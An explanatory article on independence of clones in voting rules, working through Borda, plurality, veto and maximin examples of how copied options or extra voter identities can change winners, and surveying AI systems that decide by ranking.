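# Independence of Clones in Votes Among AI Agents: Can Copies of a Proposal or of a Voter Capture the Decision?

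## What is a clone in a vote, and what does independence of clones require?

Software agents that must act together can choose a plan by voting. Each agent ranks the plans, and a voting rule turns the rankings into one winner. Some voting rules have a property called independence of clones, which means that adding copies of a plan doesn't affect whether some version of that plan wins. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduced the property for elections among people, but the definitions apply unchanged to votes among programs.

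Voting among programs is an old idea in multi-agent planning. *Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare* (1994) proposed a method in which agents vote at each step on the group's next joint action. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1997), in *A heuristic technique for multi-agent planning*, had agents with separate goals plan together towards a state of consensus, and considered what to do about agents that manipulate the process. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Cloning in Elections*, identified this setting as one where copying is practical. An agent can change a minor step of its plan and submit the result as another plan, whereas a campaign manager has to find a similar candidate and persuade them to stand.

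An agent's plan might lose alone but win once copies of it are on the ballot, which would be a capture of the decision. Copies need not come from an attacker. *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2011) points out that the space of possible joint plans can be huge. Some of those plans will be very similar whether or not anyone intends it.

### Ballots, profiles and ways of counting

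The things on the ballot, whether plans, answers or models, are "options" here; the voting literature says "candidates" or "alternatives". A ballot is one voter's ranking of all the options, best first, and a profile is the full list of ballots. Suppose that seven agents rank three plans:

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 1 | B > A > C |

A voting rule takes a profile and returns the winner, or several winners if there is a tie. Plurality elects the option ranked first on the most ballots, so plan A wins 4 to 3.

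The Borda count uses the whole ranking. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest total wins. With three plans, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Plan A gets 4×2 + 1×1 = 9 points, plan B gets 4×1 + 3×2 = 10, and plan C gets 2, so B wins. According to Tideman, Borda's reason for counting this way was that each option a voter places below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit.

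Pairwise majority compares two options by how many voters rank each above the other. Four of the seven agents rank A above B, and five rank A above C. A is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by pairwise majority. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three agents vote A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

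The Borda count therefore elects B for the seven agents, although A is the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the debate over which of two such options should win to an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and says there are good arguments for each. Borda totals matter for the study of copying because each is the sum of an option's pairwise counts. B's 10 points, for example, are 3 from the comparison with A and 7 from the comparison with C. A new option on the ballot adds a term to every total, even if nobody wants it to win.

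Plurality and the Borda count treat voters alike (anonymity) and options alike (neutrality). If two agents swap ballots, the winner stays the same, and if every agent swaps A and B in its ranking, A and B swap places in the result. These are ordinary fairness requirements, but they rule out two easy defences against copies, because an anonymous rule cannot discount a ballot based on who cast it, and a neutral rule cannot favour an original plan over a later copy based on its name or submission date.

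### Clone sets

A clone set is a group of two or more options, short of the whole ballot, that every voter ranks next to one another. Voters may disagree about the order inside the group and about where the group belongs, but no voter may place an outside option between two members. In symbols, write x ≻ᵢ z when voter i ranks x above z. Then S is a clone set if, for every voter i, all x and y in S and every z outside S,

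x ≻ᵢ z if and only if y ≻ᵢ z.

The seven agents' profile contains no clones. The single ballot B > A > C puts A between B and C, the four ballots A > B > C put B between A and C, and the other two put C between A and B. Elkind and colleagues give an example with clones, in which three voters rank four options as a > b > c > d, b > d > c > a and a > b > d > c. Here c and d are clones, and b, c and d together also form a clone set. Clone sets can be nested like this when, for instance, a group chooses among projects that each come in several variants.

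Whether options are clones depends only on how voters rank them, not on their content or wording. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, defend the word "clone" with a spatial picture. Voters locate options in a space of attributes, and if all voters see two options at the same point, none of them will rank a third option in between. But options at different points can also stay together in a profile, simply because no voter happened to rank another option between them. Two plans with nothing in common are therefore clones if every agent ranks them together, while a single agent who puts a third plan between two plans that differ by one word prevents them from being clones.

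It is unclear how often real ballots meet this strict definition. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, considers exact clones unlikely in large political elections, because with so many voters some will have unconventional preferences. Elkind and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that agents rank minor variations of a plan side by side. Both could be right, since they are describing different electorates. Options that most but not all voters rank next to one another are near-copies, and a guarantee about exact clones does not automatically cover them.

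### The two conditions

Tideman's interest in the problem goes back to a school election. At 12, Tideman was a nominee for class treasurer, along with a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, Tideman nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11.

Suppose Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's voters all ranked Michelle second. Michelle and Charlotte are then clones, and without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would have beaten Tideman 23 to 13. If Tideman's voters also ranked Michelle second, she lost despite being the Condorcet winner.

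Independence of clones forbids results of this kind. Let P be a profile, S a clone set in it and x a member of S. Write P₋ₓ for the profile that remains after the removal of x from every ballot, and f(P) for the set of winners that the rule f returns. The rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions for every such P, S and x:

1. A member of S wins before the removal exactly when one of the remaining members of S wins after it. In symbols, f(P) ∩ S ≠ ∅ if and only if f(P₋ₓ) ∩ (S \ {x}) ≠ ∅.
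2. An option z outside S wins before the removal exactly when z wins after it. In symbols, z ∈ f(P) if and only if z ∈ f(P₋ₓ).

Zavist and Tideman call these two conditions independence of "clone choice" and of "non-clone choice". The conditions also cover adding a copy, which changes the profile from P₋ₓ to P. Plurality violates both in the school election, because removing Charlotte changes the winner from Tideman to Michelle.

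If a rule always returns a single winner, the second condition implies the first, but the first does not imply the second, because adding a clone can also change which of the other options wins. Tideman gives a Borda election with 48 voters and five options, v, w, x, y and z, in which v and w are clones and neither comes close to winning. With w on the ballot, y beats x by 103 points to 94, but without w, x beats y by 79 to 72. The first condition holds because v and w lose either way, but the second fails because removing w changes the winner from y to x. An agent may therefore have a reason to copy an option that it does not want.

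The conditions do not specify which member of the clone set should win. A rule can elect the copy without violating either condition, even if every voter prefers the original. A stronger property, composition consistency, governs the choice among clones.

Independence of clones is weaker than the requirement that removing any losing option leave the winner in place. Some practical rules satisfy independence of clones, but Zavist and Tideman explain that majority cycles prevent any practical rule from meeting the stronger requirement. Suppose a rule picks one winner and follows the majority whenever two options remain. If it elects A when the three agents' preferences form a cycle, removing the loser B makes C the winner, because C beats A by two to one. The same problem arises if the rule elects B or C.

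### Copies that hurt and copies that help

Rules that fail the test can fail it in opposite directions. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, call plurality "clone-negative", because copies lower an option's chances, and the Borda count "clone-positive", because copies raise them. A profile that they use to illustrate clone sets happens to show both effects. It has 35 voters, and b and c are clones:

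| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a > b > c > d |
| 4 | a > c > b > d |
| 7 | b > c > d > a |
| 9 | c > b > d > a |
| 13 | d > a > b > c |

Treat c as the copy and count the ballots with and without it:

| Rule | Without c | With c |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | **b 16**, d 13, a 6 | **d 13**, c 9, b 7, a 6 |
| Borda count | **d 42**, b 38, a 25 | **b 60**, d 55, c 51, a 44 |

Under plurality, the copy splits b's sixteen first-place votes, so d wins. Under the Borda count, adding the same copy to the same ballots changes the winner from d to b.

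Whether copying helps or hurts an option determines which option an attacker should copy. Under plurality it hurts, so the attacker should copy a rival, as Tideman did when he nominated Charlotte. Elkind and colleagues work out how much an attacker can achieve this way. Copying an option lowers its first-place score and leaves all other scores unchanged. An agent whose option has s first places can therefore bring a rival with r first places down to s or fewer by splitting it into ⌈r/s⌉ versions (r/s, rounded up), provided that the rival's supporters divide evenly enough among the versions. In the school election r was 23 and s was 13, so two versions were enough.

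The attacker does not control how voters order the copies. If the rival's supporters all rank the same version highest, that version keeps all the rival's first-place votes and the attack fails, so under plurality the attack is never certain to succeed. But if voters order the copies at random, any option that at least one voter ranks first can be made to win or tie with a probability as close to 1 as the attacker wants, by adding enough copies.

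An agent can gain under the Borda count by copying its own option. Tideman notes that an option x improves its score relative to the others when every voter ranks a new option immediately below it. Copies can help their own side under other rules too. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website that asks consumers to vote for their two favourite cameras. If 60% prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak and 40% prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony, Nikon wins because everyone votes for it. If the list also includes a second, similar Sony model, the Sony enthusiasts are likely to give both votes to Sony, and a Sony camera then wins with 60% support, against 40% for Nikon.

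### Copied options and copied voters

In all these cases, the list of options grows while the voters stay the same. An agent can also leave the options unchanged and register extra voter identities for itself, each of which casts a ballot. These extra identities are called Sybil identities.

In the seven-agent example, Plan A has four first places to B's three and is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the agent that votes B > A > C registers two more identities, which cast the same ballot. Plan B now has five first places to A's four, beats A by 5 to 4 and beats C by 9 to 0. Every rule that elects the Condorcet winner therefore switches from A to B, including rules that are independent of clones. The switch breaks neither condition, because both compare P with P₋ₓ, which have the same voters and different options, so they don't limit the effect of extra ballots. Anonymity makes the problem worse,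 because an anonymous rule must treat the nine ballots as if they came from nine separate agents.

Extra identities cancel out under a homogeneous voting rule if every agent adds the same number and votes the same way with every identity. Tideman defines a rule as homogeneous if repeating the entire profile any number of times leaves the winners unchanged. An agent gains by having more identities than the others.

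A limit on identities does not protect a vote against copied options either. In the 35-voter profile, each voter casts exactly one ballot, and adding c still changes the winner under both plurality and the Borda count.

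## How can copies of one option win a Borda count?

Ten agents choose between two plans, A and B. Nine rank A above B and one ranks B above A. A therefore wins the Borda count by 9 points to 1. The agent that prefers B then submits more versions of it, each slightly worse than the original, such as the same plan with a pointless extra step. All ten agents notice the difference and rank the worse versions directly below B. With k of these copies, the profile is:

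| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | A > B > B₁ > … > Bₖ |
| 1 | B > B₁ > … > Bₖ > A |

A has k + 1 options below it on nine ballots and none on the tenth, so it gets 9(k + 1) points. B has k options below it on nine ballots and k + 1 on the tenth, so it gets 9k + k + 1 = 10k + 1 points.

| Copies of B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | 45 | 41 |
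| 8 | 81 | 81 |
| 9 | 90 | 91 |

Eight copies produce a tie and nine make B the winner, even though nine out of ten agents still prefer A to B.

### Where the points come from

A Borda total is the sum of an option's pairwise counts, so it is easy to work out what one more option does to it. Write W(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. A new option z adds W(c, z) points to option c and W(a, z) points to a rival a. The difference between c and a therefore changes by

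W(c, z) − W(a, z).

If z is a worse copy of B, all ten agents rank B above it and nine rank A above it. Each such copy gives B ten points and A nine, which cuts A's lead by one point. A led by eight points, so eight copies produce a tie.

Each of the nine ballots gives A a one-point lead over B, however many copies there are, because B comes directly after A. With k copies, the tenth ballot gives B a lead of k + 1 points, because all the copies lie between B and A. With nine copies, that ballot therefore counts ten times as much as any other in the comparison between A and B.

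*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives a reasonable argument for counting this way. An observer sees a voter's ranking but not how strongly the voter feels, and has no prior reason to treat the options differently. The expected difference in value between x and y is then larger when the voter ranks a third option between them, and the Borda count uses this information. But if the third option is a copy of x, its position next to x gives no information about how far x is above y.

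Maskin also proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets a short list of standard conditions plus one new one. The new condition is that the group's ranking of x and y must stay the same if every voter keeps the two in the same order with the same number of options between them. Copying can change the group's ranking without violating this condition because it changes the number of options between the two. The tenth agent ranks B above A both before and after the copying, but the number of options between them rises from zero to nine.

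*The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (Dummett, 1998) describes adding an option just below the favoured one as the classical example of this kind of manipulation. Dummett argues that the rule is flawed because it treats every step down a ballot as the same distance, which penalises options for being unlike the others. He thought that strategic use of the device was "not greatly to be feared", but this is less reassuring for software agents, which can produce a worse version of a plan with almost no effort.

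### Which losing options can win

Elkind and colleagues showed that a losing option c can be made to win or tie by some set of copies, ordered in some way by the voters, exactly when, for every rival, at least one voter ranks c above it. This can be a different voter for each rival.

To see why c needs this, suppose every voter ranks a above c. Copies stay next to their originals, so however many are added, every ballot still has every version of a above every version of c. A higher place always earns more points, so every version of a gets a higher total than every version of c. *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) applies the same argument to any rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, and to new options of any kind.

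For the other direction, suppose at least one voter prefers c to each rival. Let n be the number of voters and S(x) the Borda total of x before any copying.

1. Add k copies of c, and let every voter rank the original above all of them.
2. The original c gains k points from every voter, or kn in total.
3. A rival a gains k points from each voter who prefers a to c. There are n − W(c, a) of those, so a gains k(n − W(c, a)).
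4. The difference between these gains is k × W(c, a), so c draws level with a once k × W(c, a) is at least S(a) − S(c).
5. Rivals that started behind c stay behind it, because none of them gains more than kn. The copies stay behind c too, because they are below it on every ballot.

The number of copies needed for at least a tie is therefore the largest value of

⌈(S(a) − S(c)) / W(c, a)⌉

over all rivals a that start ahead of c, where the brackets mean rounding up. One more copy is always enough to win outright. Copying other options can't do the job with fewer copies, because a copy of any option improves c's position against a by at most one point per ballot, and only on ballots that have c above a.

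In the seven-agent profile from the previous section, plan C can never win this way, because all seven agents rank B above C. Plan A trails B by 9 points to 10, and four agents prefer A to B, so one worse copy of A is enough for A to win by 16 to 13. Berker and colleagues give an example in which 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. Option b trails by 24 points, but one worse copy of b gains it 38 points on a, enough for b to win by 138 to 124.

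In a vote between two options, the number of copies needed for a tie doesn't depend on the number of voters, n. If a share p of the voters supports the losing option, the gap is n(1 − 2p) and the number of supporters is np, so a tie takes 1/p − 2 copies, rounded up.

| Support for the losing option | Copies for at least a tie | Copies to win outright |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 |
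| 10% | 8 | 9 |
| 1% | 98 | 99 |

### Voters who order the copies differently

So far every voter has ranked the original above its copies. Suppose instead that only t voters do, and the rest rank every copy above the original. Each copy then adds t points to the original's score and one point per supporter to the rival's. The original catches up only if t is greater than the number of voters who prefer the rival.

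This condition is hard for an unpopular option to meet. In the ten-agent example, all ten agents have to rank B above its copies. If a single agent puts every copy above B, each copy gives nine points to B and nine to A, so the gap stays at eight points however many copies are added. In the vote with 62 and 38 supporters, one copy is enough to win only if more than 86 of the 100 voters rank the original above it.

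In a close vote, a copy can help its original win even if some voters prefer the copy. The *Borda* documentation page for pref-voting, a software package for studying voting rules, gives an example in which two options tie among four voters. When a copy of one option is added and three of the four voters rank it below the original, the original beats the other option by 5 points to 4.

Voters who cannot tell the copies apart may order them at random, as Elkind and colleagues assume. Suppose c got j points from a ballot before the copying. With k copies added, the versions of c get j, j + 1, and so on up to j + k points from that ballot, an average of j + k/2. Over all n ballots, the average version gets S(c) + nk/2 points. Each extra copy therefore adds only n/2 points to the average version's score, compared with n points for an original that everyone ranks first among the versions.

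A rival that beats c by pairwise majority gains more than n/2 points per copy, which is more than the average version of c gains. In the ten-agent example, the average version of B has 1 + 5k points and A has 9 + 9k, so each copy increases A's lead over the average version by four points.

#### When copying an option guarantees that it wins

An agent might want a result that holds however the voters order the copies. At least one version always has a total at or above the versions' average. An even number of voters can keep every version at exactly that average if half of them rank the versions in one order and the other half in the reverse order, so the agent can be certain only of the average total.

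From this, Elkind and colleagues derive the exact conditions for an even number of voters and an attacker that copies only c. The attacker can guarantee a win or a tie if c is currently losing and there is a whole number k that meets two conditions:

1. Every rival a that is ahead of c must lose to c by pairwise majority, and k must be at least 2(S(a) − S(c)) / (W(c, a) − W(a, c)).
2. For every rival b that is level with or behind c but beats c by pairwise majority, k must be at most 2(S(c) − S(b)) / (W(b, c) − W(c, b)).

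The first condition requires enough copies for the cloned option to catch the rivals ahead of it, and the second limits the number of copies so that no rival behind it overtakes it. If no such k exists, there is always an ordering that defeats the attack. For an odd number of voters, the conditions are still sufficient, but Elkind and colleagues could prove only a slightly weaker version of the converse.

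In a vote between two options, the loser can never meet the first condition, since its only rival has the majority. With three or more options, the condition favours options that have majorities on their side but lose the Borda count. One example is Plan A in the seven-agent profile, which beats B by 4 to 3 but trails it by one point in the Borda count. With three copies added, the versions of A average 19.5 points, so at least one has 20 or more, whatever order the agents put them in. B has 19, so a version of A wins.

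#### How far luck can help

The versions' average score can mislead when an attacker may accept a good chance of winning instead of a guarantee, because only the highest-scoring version has to beat the rival. Suppose two agents vote for A and one for B, and each orders K versions of B at random. The expected number of versions that outscore A is (K − 1)(K − 2)/(6K). With 20 versions that is 2.85, so B has a very good chance of winning even though A has a two-thirds majority.

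The chance that a version wins by luck falls quickly as the group or the majority grows. In the ten-agent example with K versions, the expected number that beat A is less than K/10!, so even with 1,000 versions the chance of success is below 0.03%. If 100 voters order 100 versions at random, the expected number of versions that outscore a rival is about four when the rival has 55 supporters and about 0.001 when it has 62. Random ordering therefore protects large groups with clear majorities fairly well, but it protects small or closely divided groups poorly.

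#### Do AI voters order copies at random?

There is some evidence that position can affect how language models choose between near-copies. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose between near-paraphrased summaries of the same news article, similar in length. Each model saw every pair in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. They usually preferred the position next to the article.

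Models also differ in how strongly they favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which swapping the order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much less one-sided, choosing the second position in 68 comparisons and the first in 38. These are pairwise choices rather than full ballots, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found position bias in rankings of whole lists, and the bias was greatest when the model wrote out the list directly.

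If many voters run on the same model and see the options in the same order, they may all favour the same copy. That copy then gains nearly n points per extra version instead of n/2, as if the others were visibly worse. Shuffling the options separately for each voter would stop the order from pushing them all towards the same copy. Allowing ties should help too. Zarei and colleagues found that an "Equal" answer, combined with a prompt to reflect on each criterion, cut the inconsistency between the two orders by 44% to 65%. If tied options share their points equally, copies that every voter ties each gain exactly n/2 points per extra version, so none can pull ahead by chance. Neither measure helps when some copies really are worse.

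### Copying a third option

An attacker can also avoid the ordering problem by copying something else. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters, in which the attacker wants c to win:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a > c > b > d |
| 1 | d > c > b > a |

Option a wins with 9 points, ahead of c with 8, b with 4 and d with 3. Copying c won't reliably help it win, because a beats c by three votes to one. With k randomly ordered copies, the average version of c has 8 + 2k points and a has 9 + 3k.

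If we add two copies of b, c gains two points from each of the four voters, because they all rank c above b, and rises to 16. Only three voters rank a above b, so a rises to 15. Option c wins, and the order of the three versions of b makes no difference, because every ballot ranks them all below c.

In this example, option b is an "inferior clone" of c that was already on the ballot. According to Elkind and colleagues, if every voter ranks the same existing option directly below c, enough copies of that option guarantee that c wins, provided that no rival is above c on every ballot. An agent could create this situation by submitting its plan with one clearly worse variant and then copying the variant. How the voters rank the bad versions among themselves doesn't matter.

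This explains why inferior copies work much better than indistinguishable ones. The original gains the full n points from a copy only if all n voters rank it above that copy, and a visible flaw in the copy gives them a reason to do so. If the copy is indistinguishable, some voters may rank it above the original, which then loses those points.

### Does the cost of copying protect the vote?

If every copy costs the same, the cheapest attack is easy to find, at least when the attacker can expect voters to order the copies favourably. The attacker uses the formula above to calculate how many copies it needs, then compares their total price with its budget. Elkind and colleagues show that this takes linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the input.

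They prove that the problem is NP-hard when prices are arbitrary. A fast method that always solved it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof translates a covering puzzle into an election. In the puzzle, there are 3K items and a list of sets of three items each, and the goal is to choose K sets that together contain every item. In the election, each item becomes a rival slightly ahead of c, and each set becomes an option whose copies help c only against the three rivals that correspond to its items. The first copy of such an option costs 1 and further copies are free, no other option can be copied at any price, and the budget is K. Option c can win only if the puzzle has a solution.

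This NP-hardness result gives a group of software agents weak protection. In the construction, the attacker can't copy c, but a real attacker would try that first. Variants of a plan also tend to cost about the same, which brings back the easy case. NP-hardness concerns the most difficult elections, and doesn't rule out an easy search on a ballot with a dozen options, where a program could try many combinations. The attacker also doesn't need the cheapest set of copies, only one that works and fits its budget.

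The attacker also doesn't need to know the ballots. Adding a copy that every voter ranks below c never weakens c against any rival, because c gains a point from every voter and no rival can gain more. An agent that is unsure how many copies it needs can therefore submit too many. It is harder to find a set of copies, possibly of several different options, that guarantees success however voters order the copies. Elkind and colleagues left open whether there is a fast method for finding such a set.

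### How plurality, veto and maximin compare

The same kind of analysis gives different results for other rules. Veto elects the option with the fewest last places. Maximin elects the option that gets the most votes in its worst pairwise comparison.

| Rule | Option to copy | Losing options that can win or tie | Guaranteed for every ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Its own, or one ranked below it | Any that no rival beats on every ballot | Sometimes |
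| Plurality | Rivals | Any with at least one first place | Never |
| Veto | Its own | Any | Always |
| Maximin | Rivals | Any that no rival beats on every ballot | Never |

Veto is the most vulnerable of the four rules to copies. In the ten-agent example, nine ballots rank B last and one ranks A last. If B is copied nine times, the original and its copies share nine last places among ten versions. However the agents order them, at least one version has no last places and beats A. Even if all ten agents preferred A, ten copies would guarantee that some version of B had no last places and tied with A.

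The same set of options can win through cloning under maximin as under the Borda count, but the attack is harder to carry out. One visible flaw in the copies is enough under the Borda count, whereas maximin requires the voters to order a rival's copies in a cycle, so that every copy loses badly to another copy. Elkind and colleagues simulated how often random orderings would leave every copy with a single vote against some other copy, the lowest score such a cycle can produce. With five voters and 20 copies it happened once in a million trials, and with seven voters it didn't happen at all.

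### Would a different version of the Borda count help?

#### Other point scales

Normalising the points, for instance by dividing them so that a first place is always worth 1, does not change the result. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019) point out in *How should we score athletes and candidates* that multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the order of the options. In the ten-agent example with nine copies, B would win by 9.1 to 9.0 instead of 91 to 90.

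Steeper scales do more to keep B from winning. Under an exponential scale, each place gets twice as many points as the one below it. With k worse copies of B, plan A gets 18 × 2ᵏ + 1 points from the ten agents and B gets only 11 × 2ᵏ, so A always beats B. The Dowdall system, which Nauru uses to elect its parliament, gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. B gets 5.5 points however many copies there are, and A always gets more than 9.

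Under either of these scales, enough worse copies still let an option win a two-way vote if more than a third of the voters support it. In the vote with 62 and 38 supporters, this takes two copies under the exponential scale and four under the Dowdall system, compared with one under the ordinary Borda count.

A steep scale also brings back vote-splitting, because it makes the rule more like plurality voting. Suppose the attacker in the same vote copies the leading option, a, so that there are four versions of it, and voters spread their rankings evenly among them. Under the exponential scale, b beats each version of a by 670 points to about 608. This attack does not work against the ordinary Borda count.

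No choice of points avoids the underlying problem. Kondratev and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Fishburn showing that, on any scale where higher places earn more points, removing one option can reverse the order of all the others.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five variants of the Borda count to the ballots from 396 American elections with at most ten candidates. Removing some of the losing candidates would have changed the winner in 3.3% to 9.6% of the elections, depending on the variant. The exponential scale (4.8%) did no better than the ordinary scale with averaged points for unranked candidates (4.3%). The candidates were not deliberate copies, so these rates measure how often the problem arises without an attacker.

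#### Incomplete ballots

Voters could also refuse to rank the copies. Suppose the nine supporters of A rank only A, while the tenth agent ranks all eleven options. Fox and Bruyns describe three ways to count incomplete ballots, and the winner depends on which one is used. They give the last place on a full ballot one point instead of none.

| Points from an incomplete ballot | A | B |
|---|---|---|
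| Ranked options get full points, unranked options get none | **100** | 11 |
| Ranked options get full points, unranked options share the rest equally | **100** | 60.5 |
| The lowest ranked option gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on | 10 | **11** |

The third method is meant to encourage full ballots, but here it helps the attacker, because a ballot that ranks only one option gives that option one point, while the attacker's ballot gives B eleven. The first two methods protect A only if its supporters leave the copies off their ballots. The first also rewards voters for naming only their favourite. Fox and Bruyns found that, under this method, some voters in 46.6% of the elections they studied could have made their preferred candidate win by shortening their ballots. If every voter names only a favourite, the count becomes a plurality vote.

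#### Limits on places and options

The organisers could instead limit how many options a voter may rank. If each ballot has room for three options, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, B's supporters can fill their ballots with B and two copies, leaving no room for A. Each of these ballots gives B a three-point lead over A, and each of the others gives A a one-point lead over B. B wins if more than a quarter of the voters support it. With L places on the ballot, a minority needs a share above 1/(L + 1) to win.

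A limit of L versions per option leads to the same threshold, because B then leads by L points on its supporters' ballots. With two versions, an option wins if more than a third of the voters support it, and with ten, it needs only more than an eleventh. A limit of one version would stop the attack, but somebody would have to decide which submissions are versions of the same option. Some repairs of the Borda count group the copies before counting, which requires the same decision.

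Limiting how many options each agent may submit is easier to enforce, but weaker. Suppose 100 agents may submit one option each. Ten prefer B, and one of them submits B while the other nine submit worse copies of it. The other 90 prefer A and submit only A. If all 100 agents rank the copies just below B, then B wins by 910 points to 900. In general, s supporters in a group of n agents can win this way if s(s + 1) > n, so about √n supporters are enough.

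The majority can respond by submitting nine worse copies of A. Both plans then have ten versions, and A wins by 800 points. So the cap protects the majority only when its members also use their allowance, and the ballot then has 20 options for a choice between two plans. The cap also depends on each agent having one identity, since an agent that registers nine more can submit all ten versions of B by itself.

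## Which AI systems decide by ranking, and what has been measured there?

Copies of a plan can capture a Borda count only if someone with a stake in the result can add options and the count uses whole rankings. Several published AI systems rank options. Most of them lack one of these features, but model leaderboards have both.

*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) presents GEDI, a module that lets language-model agents vote under several rules. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Wang and Huang had one model answer a question eight times and held a ranked vote among its answers. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system that develops strategies for groups with conflicting interests. The Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common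 ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), writes statements that people who disagree can endorse. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), proposes research hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. On leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users vote on pairs of answers from competing AI models.

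| System | Who adds options | Who votes | Rule | Does anything merge duplicates first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEDI | Benchmark authors | Language-model agents | Ten methods | No need, since the answer choices are fixed |
| Ranked-voting self-consistency | Benchmark authors, or the model itself on open questions | Eight samples of one model | Instant runoff, Borda or reciprocal rank | No step in the published method |
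| Lark | The system, which also copies leading strategies | Simulated stakeholders | Borda, weighted by influence | No step in the published method |
| Habermas Machine | A language model | A model that predicts each person's ranking, then the people themselves | Schulze | No, it relies on the voting rule |
| Co-Scientist | AI agents | An AI agent that compares pairs | Elo ratings | No, but a map of similar hypotheses guides the pairings |
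| Model leaderboards | AI developers | Users who compare pairs | Bradley-Terry scores | No known step |

### Votes among answers to a question

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems of language-model agents and found that most let a single agent decide or took a plurality vote. As far as they knew, every system that voted used plurality or a variation of it, such as requiring unanimity. They used GEDI to compare ten methods on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. In three of the methods, one agent decides. The other seven were plurality, numerical ratings, the Borda count, maximin, Bucklin voting, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs. Group decisions were generally more accurate than a single agent's, though the gains depended heavily on the model. Most of the voting methods needed only three agents to be effective.

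These tests did not measure the effect of copying, because no agent could add an answer. The paper also compares typical rules on five criteria, but independence of clones is not among them. It marks both the Borda count and Ranked Pairs as failing the requirement that irrelevant options must not affect the result. A developer who relied on that comparison would not learn that Ranked Pairs, unlike the Borda count, ignores exact clones.

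On open questions, a model can supply its own options. In Wang and colleagues' method, each of eight responses is a ranked list of likely answers, and one of three rules combines the lists. One rule, "mean reciprocal rank," uses the same point scale as the Dowdall system. On six datasets, the small model Qwen-2.5-3B averaged 60.1% accuracy with an ordinary vote among single answers and 64.7% to 65.1% with ranked lists. The choice of ranking rule mattered less, changing average accuracy by at most about one percentage point for three of the small models.

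When responses name the same answer in different words, that answer can lose even under the Borda count. One of the paper's sample questions asks which language people use in Cameroon. Suppose eight responses each list five answers, worth 5 points down to 1. Five responses put French first and English second, and three do the reverse, so French wins by 37 points to 35. If two of the five write "French language" instead, "French" drops to 27 points and English wins. Clones usually help each other under Borda, but only when voters rank them side by side. Here no response lists both names, so the answer's points are split, as its votes would be under plurality.

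### Systems that produce their own near-copies

Lark copies options on purpose. In each generation, simulated stakeholders rank the strategies, and each stakeholder's Borda points count in proportion to its influence weight. The system then copies a strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(R − R̄)/τ)),

where R is the strategy's score after a penalty for length, R̄ is the average score and τ controls how strongly the system favours high scores. An average strategy therefore has a 50% chance of gaining a copy. A language model adapts the copy to a particular subgroup or goal, and the copy can compete in the next generation.

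Tanugula and colleagues state that Lark's voting mechanism is "robust to strategic manipulation". The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that this cannot be true in general. Under any deterministic rule for three or more options where every option can win and no single voter always gets its favourite, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking. With k strategies, Lark's rule can be exempt from the theorem only if one stakeholder has at least (k − 1)/k of the total influence.

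A small example shows both kinds of manipulation. Stakeholder 1 has 55% of the influence and ranks X > Y > Z. Stakeholder 2 has 45% and ranks Y > X > Z.

| Change | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **1.55** | 1.45 | X |
| Stakeholder 2 reports Y > Z > X | 1.10 | **1.45** | Y |
| Both vote honestly, but a worse copy of Y joins | 2.10 | **2.45** | Y |
| Both vote honestly, but worse copies of X and Y join | **3.10** | 2.90 | X |

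Lark's stakeholders are simulations, so they may have no reason to lie. Its random copying is a more realistic problem than lying, because the winner can depend on which strategies happened to be copied. But copying also helped Lark when Tanugula and colleagues tested it on 30 invented scenarios with language models as judges. Removing it lowered Lark's score by 3.5 points out of 50, more than removing any other component. Replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered the score by 2.4 points. A ranked rule that ignores clones might keep the benefits of both copying and ranking, but Tanugula and colleagues did not test one.

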